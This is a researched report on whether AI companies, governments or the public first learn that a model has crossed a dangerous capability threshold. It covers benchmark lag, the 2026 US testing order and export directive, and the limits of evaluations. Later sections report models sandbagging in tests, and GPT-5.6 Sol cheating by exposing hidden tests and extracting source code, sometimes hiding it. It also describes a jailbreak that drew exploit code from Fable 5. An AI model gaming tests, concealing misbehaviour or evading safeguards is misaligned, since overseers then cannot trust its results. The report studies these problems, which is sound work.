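Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. It combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and it averaged four months. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October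 2025, found a lag of about three months.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. To account for uncertainty in the benchmark scores, Epoch repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated the scores. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of recalculations. Noisier scores make this test easier to pass. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 when it came out five months earlier, on November 18. By score alone, Kimi was therefore at least five months behind at release. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

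The lag also depends on the developer. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

For dangerous capabilities, a general average is less useful than a test of the capability itself. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, used a version of Epoch's index restricted to cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found a lag of four months on narrow tasks and seven on longer attacks against simulated networks, compared with six to ten months for earlier models. Its American counterpart, CAISI,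 judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, including some that were already public. The three assessments are roughly consistent, and open-weight models are clearly behind in cybersecurity, by about half a year and by more when an attack has many steps.

A model that far behind can still do harm. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes an experiment on the Firefox browser. The code for a security fix can become public before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

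If these lags hold, a developer that releases a model with a new cyber ability in January should expect a comparable model to become available for anyone to download between May and August. That limits how long it can reserve the ability for approved customers. A test by the evaluation company Vals suggests that the head start can be small. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report based on a *WIRED* article, Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, achieved about 81% of the goals, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder exercise, which required getting from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model scored 27 out of 31 and DeepSeek's scored 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model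 and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. However, two exercises are a small sample, and Sol isn't OpenAI's strongest model.

### Why the open-weight lag doesn't measure the capability gap

All these comparisons measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed models that outsiders have been able to test. Epoch acknowledges that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so its estimate may be too low. The measured lag would be the same whether companies' unreleased models were one month or twelve months ahead of their released ones.

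Comparing release dates can understate a lab's lead. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 rivalled it by January 2025, a lag of four months. But OpenAI had an early form of o1 by November 2023, about fourteen months before R1.

Withholding models can even make the measured lag shorter. If a company keeps its newest model to itself, the best public closed model stays the same, and open-weight developers have more time to catch up. A shrinking lag in the index could therefore mean either that open-weight developers are getting faster or that the leaders are holding more back.

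Open-weight developers might also need considerably longer than four to seven months to match a model that hasn't been released. Shlegeris thinks they probably train their models substantially on the answers of closed ones, which they can't do with a model that only its developer can use. The four-to-seven-month estimate is for models they can query.

### How long technical secrets last

Even without access to a rival's model, a developer might find the same methods independently. Shlegeris cites the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them when Google DeepMind published them. But he has also heard of a case where rivals had not caught up: OpenAI was keeping secret its work on training models to reason step by step, and wrongly assumed that the other companies knew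 about it too.

Both secrets eventually came out, and so did the third that he considers important for safety, an early finding about the limits of training models on long tasks by trial and error. He concludes that there are probably fewer such secrets now. Open-weight developers have less computing power and worse data, and they publish much of what they do. He doesn't think they could be so close behind if the leaders' methods were radically better. He recognises that his point about imitation weakens this inference, because a developer can learn from the answers of a rival's model without knowing the rival's methods.

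Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists and prominent sceptics of sudden leaps in AI, make a different argument, about how slowly technology spreads. It applies to secret leads only by extension. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a new capability from the making of useful products and from the slower process by which people adopt them and adapt to them. He stresses the big gap between models and products. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor present this view as an alternative to a worldview centred on superintelligence. On their account, a company with a secret model would have completed only the first stage, and would still have to do most of the work of changing the world, much of it in public.

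This argument is persuasive about the economy, where a hospital or bank may take years to change how it works, but less so about the capabilities that companies set thresholds for. Someone who steals a model that can break into networks doesn't need to wait for anyone else to adopt it. A developer can start using a new model for its own AI research the day it's ready.

### Whether the insiders' advantage is about to grow

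Shlegeris expects insiders' advantage to shrink at first, as competition makes companies release models faster, and then perhaps to become much larger. It would grow if one company pulled ahead, for example because its AI was speeding up its research, and was confident enough of its lead to stop worrying about its rivals' releases. He therefore accepts much of the feedback argument but thinks the gap is small today. His disagreement with people who expect a secret crossing is mostly about whether any company will get that far ahead.

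By late 2026, no company had a clear lead in released models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on October 23 that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than any Gemini model had been since February. A company might have a bigger lead in models it hasn't released, but it couldn't easily be sure of that lead because its rivals may be hiding models too, and this uncertainty gives it a reason to keep releasing.

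The other part of the condition, that AI speeds up the research, is closer to being met. According to Financial Express, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. In November the company declared that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research, though it based that declaration on what it expected to happen. But OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, so faster research at Anthropic needn't mean a longer lead.

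Shlegeris also expects outsiders to learn less as companies sell more finished products, such as coding agents and research assistants, because customers can't see exactly what the underlying model is doing. These products have higher profit margins, so companies have a reason to favour them. There are signs of this shift at Anthropic. In the third quarter, more than half of its customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the past year used one of its applications as well as its developer platform, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. These customers still had direct access to the models, so the shift has probably not hidden much yet.

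Regulation could lead companies to disclose more about the models they use internally. Shlegeris mentions California's Senate Bill 53, under which companies report every three months on the risks from these models. Those reports go to a state emergency office, so they may do little to inform the public directly.

A constant delay would matter more if progress sped up, as the commenter in the 2025 dispute also pointed out. Shlegeris worries that outsiders' research could then be out of date before they finished it, and that the public might have its say only after companies had made irreversible decisions.

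## The case that governments will know before the public does

American and British officials test some of the leading models before release, often in a form that customers never get. People who expect governments to know before the public think this will continue, because a model that can break into networks or help design a weapon is a national security matter. Companies also have reasons to tell officials about such a model. A company may want government contracts or help against foreign thieves. It may also, as Kokotajlo expects, prefer to brief officials itself before a whistleblower can.

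In June 2026 the American government went beyond testing. It forced one company to withdraw its newest models and asked another to limit a launch to approved customers.

### How testers get a model before release

The American testing body, a small part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026. By mid-October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release, and the developers may supply versions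 with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

Officials who can use a model without its safeguards can learn things about it that the public won't learn even after release. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, are the same underlying model. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Fable 5, the public version, passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. A customer could therefore use Fable 5 every day without seeing what the underlying model can do to a computer network.

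Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also gets models early. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had AISI, the American government, private organisations and its own teams try to defeat the model's safeguards. Together they spent thousands of hours on this, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Official testers also have security clearances, which most outside evaluators lack. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer gives this as one reason private testing can't replace government reviews. It seems a good reason for tests on biological and nuclear weapons, where a tester may need secret information to judge whether a model's answer would work.

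### What the June 2026 order says

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, although his administration had generally opposed new safety rules for AI. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes the change in position partly to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April because it could find and exploit software flaws.

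The order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage, decides which models qualify. The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model still under development qualifies, give the government access to a model that does, and work with officials to choose the first outside partners.

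The government's access lasts up to 30 days and, under the order, ends on the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives the same end date, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* counts the days to public release.

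Officials could have a model months before the public does. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026), from the law firm Fenwick, notes that public release typically follows the partner phase, so ordinary customers may wait longer than 30 days. Suppose a company releases a model to officials on March 1, to partners on March 31 and to the public on June 1. Officials would have it 92 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, officials would get the model on May 2, only 30 days before the public.

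Thirty days is also a maximum. The order sets no minimum, so a company could offer testers a weekend and still be taking part.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or advance clearance, but it does not promise that the government will never block a model. Another clause preserves departments' existing legal authority, and the Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days later.

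### The restrictions of June and July

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, it received an export control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted internal use as well as sales. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

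The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the exploit task on eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and outsiders could test most of them.

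On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz report that he did not mention relaxing the limits on Fable 5. So for a few days, a small group could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while the public still couldn't use Fable 5. This makes sense if officials trusted the approved users more than the safeguards. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, although the filter also blocks harmless requests more often.

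OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. It had been previewing the model with the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it didn't expect a limit of around 20 partners, each needing the government's approval. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

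The limited release began on June 26, and the public release followed on July 9, after CAISI had done more testing. Officials had therefore known about the model for roughly six weeks before ordinary customers could use it. But OpenAI published test results and a system card on June 26, so the public learned about the model only about a month after the government did.

OpenAI reported that the strongest version, Sol, was below Critical, the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity, but the government had still restricted the model. According to DW, officials were concerned that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find weaknesses in software.

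### Whether the companies had a choice

The administration gave two accounts of its role. When Fable 5 returned, Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). About a week later, a White House official denied that the government had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that testing was voluntary and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

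The official's statement doesn't fit Anthropic's case, because an export control is a legal order. It is formally true of OpenAI, which described its restriction as voluntary. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. But OpenAI agreed to the final limits two weeks after the government forced its main rival to switch off its best models overnight. A company in that position would find it hard to refuse a request.

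Both companies objected. OpenAI said this kind of government access process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent rules. It argued that if every company had to recall a model over a single narrow weakness, new releases would essentially halt across the industry.

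GPT-5.6 is a fairly clear case of the government knowing first. Fable 5 isn't, because the public already had the model when the directive arrived. The government had helped test the safeguards before launch, but it was a report from Amazon that alarmed it. If Anthropic is right that the technique was minor, testers may have seen similar behaviour and considered it unimportant. Even then, officials would have had early access without deciding in advance what would worry them.

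### The framework nobody outside can read

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On August 4, officials went through it with the companies. The officials didn't plan to publish it, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

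Some of the framework's contents came out anyway. People briefed on the meetings said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it leaves out open-weight models. If a company releases the weights of a dangerous model without showing it to anyone first, officials will learn about it when everyone else does. That matters less while open-weight models are months behind closed ones, since officials have probably already seen a similar ability in a closed model.

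Secrecy about the rules also affects competition. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. A small developer can't easily judge whether to join a scheme whose rules it hasn't read.

The administration has since added other voluntary measures. On October 16, CAISSI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control, and asked developers to report such incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA. The guidance is aimed particularly at systems that aren't yet public, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, so officials could learn from a report about a model that no company has offered for testing. This depends on the developer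 noticing the incident and choosing to report it.

At the end of September, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord that he called morally binding. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. It met the companies in early December, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). The companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have the committee meet by January 31, 2027. Auditors inside a company could see models that never reach CAISSI. But it isn't clear how much they would pass on to officials, and as of early November the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the accord.

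The American AI Security Act, a bill that Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on November 10, would replace the voluntary approach for some models. Developers would have to give the NSA access to those models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

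The bill will lapse in early January, when a new Congress begins, unless its sponsors reintroduce it. The Democrats won both chambers in November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it would need to pass, but probably not the 67 Senate and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto. He thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as mandatory reporting of incidents to Congress and protection for whistleblowers.

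### What officials may still miss

The largest gap is for models that a company never plans to release. The order's 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners, and the proposed law would also require a review before release. Developers can ask the NSA about a model under development but don't have to. *AI 2027* imagined the same weakness in Britain's agreement with OpenBrain, which covered only external deployment. A company might never plan to release a model that does its AI research, and people who expect a secret crossing worry mostly about models of that kind.

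The order directs the agencies to use the classified benchmarks to measure cyber abilities, so an automated researcher that was mediocre at hacking might not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements with the companies are broader, so its testers could still examine such a model if they received it.

Testers also have little time. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing, measured in A100 chips, on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, which are tricks that unlock a whole class of forbidden behaviour. To repeat that work in 30 days, the government would need about 970 of those chips running day and night. Weaknesses in agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, also take time to find. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor explains in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that someone has to go through all of an agent's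 steps, because a test that only checks whether it booked the right flight will miss a huge mistake along the way.

CAISI has few resources for this. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's and about 1% of what Delaney and Acharya estimated a single frontier training run would cost. The Associated Press reports that it has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months. His predecessor lasted only days. Jake Taylor, who established the center and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that models are improving quickly but the capacity to check them is not.

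The companies make up for some of this. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington during the GPT-5.6 tests. Anthropic has promised the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It has also promised computing power for the tests and staff to work alongside the testers. CAISI could probably do much less without this help. But Anthropic would normally judge which models qualify, and a company that provides the model, the experts and the computers has a lot of influence over what testers find.

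The case therefore seems strong for a closed model that a cooperative American company is about to sell, but weak for one that the company keeps internal.

### Which governments would know

The United States is by far the best placed government to know before the public does. Most leading developers are American, and the June directive showed that the government can cut off a model within hours. Officials may still know less than the companies' own staff, who usually start using a model before officials see it.

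Britain has a larger testing body and much less power. AISI gets American models because the companies agree to provide them, and it can't stop a release in California. Its access also depends on Washington. The June 12 directive applied to all foreign nationals, which, as worded, would have included AISI's British testers.

The European Union has legal powers that Britain lacks. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models on the EU market, and can request access to evaluate them if that information isn't enough or if it is investigating serious risks. But the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so these powers are weakest when a model would probably first cross a dangerous threshold. A company could also keep a model out of Europe, which would leave the Commission with little power over it.

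Most other governments have no early access and learn about a model when the public does, or slightly earlier if an ally tells them. Within the United States, New York State also lacks early access. Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state testing programme with more than 80 scientists, but they can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The state's RAISE Act will require more reports from 2027 but will not give the scientists unreleased models.

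A hostile government might learn more about a model's capabilities than the American government does. Wiblin says it is entirely possible that China is stealing the weights of American models, though he gives no evidence of a particular theft. With the weights, China could test a model without limits, while CAISI can test one only on terms that the developer accepts.

### Whether governments tell the public what they find

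AISI publishes some of its results, such as those from its cyber tests of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Anyone could already download that model, so the results only added detail about a known danger.

Some findings about non-public systems come out too, as the account by Charnock and colleagues of official testers getting around the companies' filters shows.

The American government's CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on the safety of certain systems. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury inconvenient findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

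The June order doesn't guarantee publication either. It lets the agencies share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention the public.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Details of how testers defeated a safeguard would help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neither reason applies to a plain statement that a model has crossed a threshold, or to the general terms of the framework. Taylor wants public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. He points to an OpenAI system's new mathematical results, which came with proofs that others could check. Tests for weapons can't be that open, but AISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that an agency can report how good a model is at cyberattacks without explaining how to carry one out.

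### A secret that lasted until 1997

A government agency can keep a discovery secret for a long time if it chooses to. GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes, hid its discovery of public-key cryptography for more than 20 years. This technique lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis of GCHQ worked out by 1970 that it was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. GCHQ disclosed their work in December 1997.

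By then the technique was in use across the internet, because outsiders had discovered it for themselves. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), and in 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as Cocks. The public got the technique within about six years of Ellis's discovery, but took another two decades to learn that GCHQ had been first. An agency could similarly hide what it knows about an AI model for much longer than it could stop others from building a similar one.

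The comparison fails in several ways. GCHQ's own staff made the discovery, and only a few people bound by secrecy law needed to know about it. With AI, a company makes the discovery and the government hears of it from the company, whose employees, investors and partners may also talk. Diffie and Hellman needed ideas and time to rediscover GCHQ's result, while a rival AI developer may need a billion dollars' worth of computing. Few organisations have that much, but those that do are already trying to build the same thing, so they would probably take months rather than years.

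Secrecy about an AI model could also do more harm in less time. GCHQ seems to have made little use of its discovery, which endangered nobody while it was secret. A company may be using a dangerous model every day, and someone could steal it, so even a few months of official silence could matter more than GCHQ's 24 years. The public knows about the GCHQ case only because the agency chose to disclose it, so the case doesn't show how often governments keep such secrets permanently.

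## The case that no one will recognise the moment of crossing

A capability threshold is a description in words, and someone has to judge from incomplete evidence whether a model fits it. If the evidence builds up slowly and experts interpret it differently, there may be no date on which anyone, including the developer, could have announced that a model had just crossed the threshold. People who expect a company or a government to know first assume that it will recognise the first dangerous AI model, as GCHQ's mathematicians recognised what they had discovered.

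### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

The best-known argument of this kind is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

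Yudkowsky argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm while checking the others, who also look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it gets people out because they all know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody risks looking foolish by leaving. He thinks there will be plenty of signs before AGI but nothing that works like an alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what the signs mean.

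One reason people might miss the crossing is that machines tend to succeed first at the impressive tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned more about how easy chess was than about progress towards AGI. A sceptic can say the same about any later success, and will sometimes be right. Experts also tend to judge how far away something is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, Yudkowsky warned that people who wait for an alarm before acting will at best act too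 late to help much.

The essay is mostly about seeing AGI coming, though, which is harder than recognising a model that already exists. Fermi's case counts against the idea that nobody will recognise a crossing. On Yudkowsky's own account, Fermi saw how to build the reactor at least three months before he built it, while people outside the project probably still thought it was decades away. He could also measure whether the reaction was sustaining itself. The example therefore better fits a secret crossing, in which insiders know and the public doesn't. The argument also applies to the developer only if it is harder to tell whether a model has a dangerous ability than whether a pile of uranium has started a chain reaction.

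Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, disputes the account of fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing. She thinks people usually escape dangers as evidence and discussion gradually build up, helped by a few who speak up early despite the embarrassment, and that fear of looking frightened slows this process but doesn't stop it. If she is right, the public could become suitably worried about dangerous models without anyone identifying the first one. But her reply is about whether people will act, so it leaves open whether anyone could tell when a crossing happened.

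Both have some support. An unsigned explainer, *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, lists playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test and driving cars among the abilities that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI systems now have these abilities, and few people took any of them as the sign. But public concern about AI rose sharply in 2023, and some people saw this as the alarm that Yudkowsky had ruled out.

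A reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that people leave when a fire alarm rings partly because they have practised since childhood, so even a fairly arbitrary signal might work if everyone had learned the response beforehand. Companies' capability thresholds are roughly this kind of alarm, since they pair a capability level with a response. But someone still has to work out when a model has reached that level.

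### What a failed test leaves open

A model that passes a fair test has the ability the test measures, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the testers having found the right way to bring it out. OpenAI tries to get as much out of a model as an attacker could, by using the model's highest settings, the best tools available and a version that almost never refuses. Even so, it regards any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model could do in the world.

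A finished model can also get better at a task without any further training. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, and it fails to break into a test network. In June, an engineer writes better instructions, gives the model a program for analysing network traffic and lets it work for fifty hours instead of five, and it succeeds. One could reasonably date the crossing to March, when training gave the model the underlying ability, or to June, when the engineer showed that the model could use it. If the crossing happened in March, the developer had a dangerous model for three months without knowing it.

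OpenAI's framework deals with part of this problem. The company retests a model after significantly changing how people can use it, for example by adding major features or releasing the weights. It also tests minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability, but only if it notices the increase. Customers may build tools that the company never thought of, so a member of the public could be the first to find out what a model can do.

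The framework leaves the final decision to people. OpenAI chooses in advance which scores on automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then considers these scores along with other evidence, including how reliable the tests are, and can ask for more work, such as a laboratory study with human participants. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendation. The official date of a crossing at OpenAI is therefore the date of this decision, which may come well after the model acquired the ability.

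Some threshold crossings can be dated only afterwards. An AI system reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent, or if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. If the faster pace began on January 1 and "several months" means three, OpenAI couldn't confirm the crossing under the second definition until about April 1, by which time it would have built three more generations of models. Anthropic's declaration in November, by contrast, came before the company had judged any particular model to have crossed.

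### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test can also be too easy, which statisticians call a ceiling effect. Once a model gets every question right, the score no longer shows how much more it could do.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new version with 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-defended web browser and operating system, where it combined previously unknown flaws into working attacks. The perfect score alone couldn't have shown that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, which requires unknown flaws in many hardened systems, because ExploitBench used known ones.

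Expert tests of this kind are slower and harder to repeat than automated ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of Anthropic's public evidence, points out that the company relies heavily on them to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for that threshold was an RNA sequence design task in the May system card for Claude Opus 4.8. A company that releases stronger models every month or two may struggle to run a full set of human trials on each.

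Anthropic's February 2026 policy also relies less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's tests on Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the concrete tests, so Anthropic had to use judgement to conclude that catastrophic risk was still low. This is a sensible way to use weak evidence, but it makes the date of any crossing less definite.

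### Models that behave differently in tests

Models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. If a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, the developer learns little about its ability from the score. OpenAI plans either to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. In both cases, someone must first suspect that the model is holding back.

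When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it saw the model reason about being evaluated. METR and OpenAI also found that the model cheated and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that most of this was done openly, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that pre-release testing can't establish whether such a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour unless testers have deep access to the company's internal systems.

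### How scoring changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model can complete it half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can run, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

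METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task doesn't allow. In one task, the model submitted unfinished work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical threshold of 40 hours to each result.

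| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Every row uses the same model and the same attempts. Only the treatment of cheating differs, and that alone determines whether the model has crossed the threshold. The confidence intervals don't resolve the question, since 40 hours is at the very top of the first and well inside the second, which extends to more than five years of full-time work.

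The choice of calculation could also move the date of a crossing by many months. If time horizons double every six months, OpenAI's models would take another 11 months to go from 11.3 hours to 40. On either of the other calculations, they had already crossed 40 hours by June.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But the model might have been able to do the work honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, but getting at hidden code takes skill, and that skill may be exactly what matters for a cybersecurity threshold. Discarding the attempts is a compromise, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

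METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and wasn't at OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which together suggested that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals. That conclusion was probably right, but a judgement that relies on the trend is least reliable for a model that departs from it, which the first dangerous one might do.

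### What each wording commits a company to

Companies often deal with this uncertainty through precautionary designation, which means treating a model as if it has reached a capability level before they are sure. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes an early example. The company couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help with dangerous weapons to need its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model under them.

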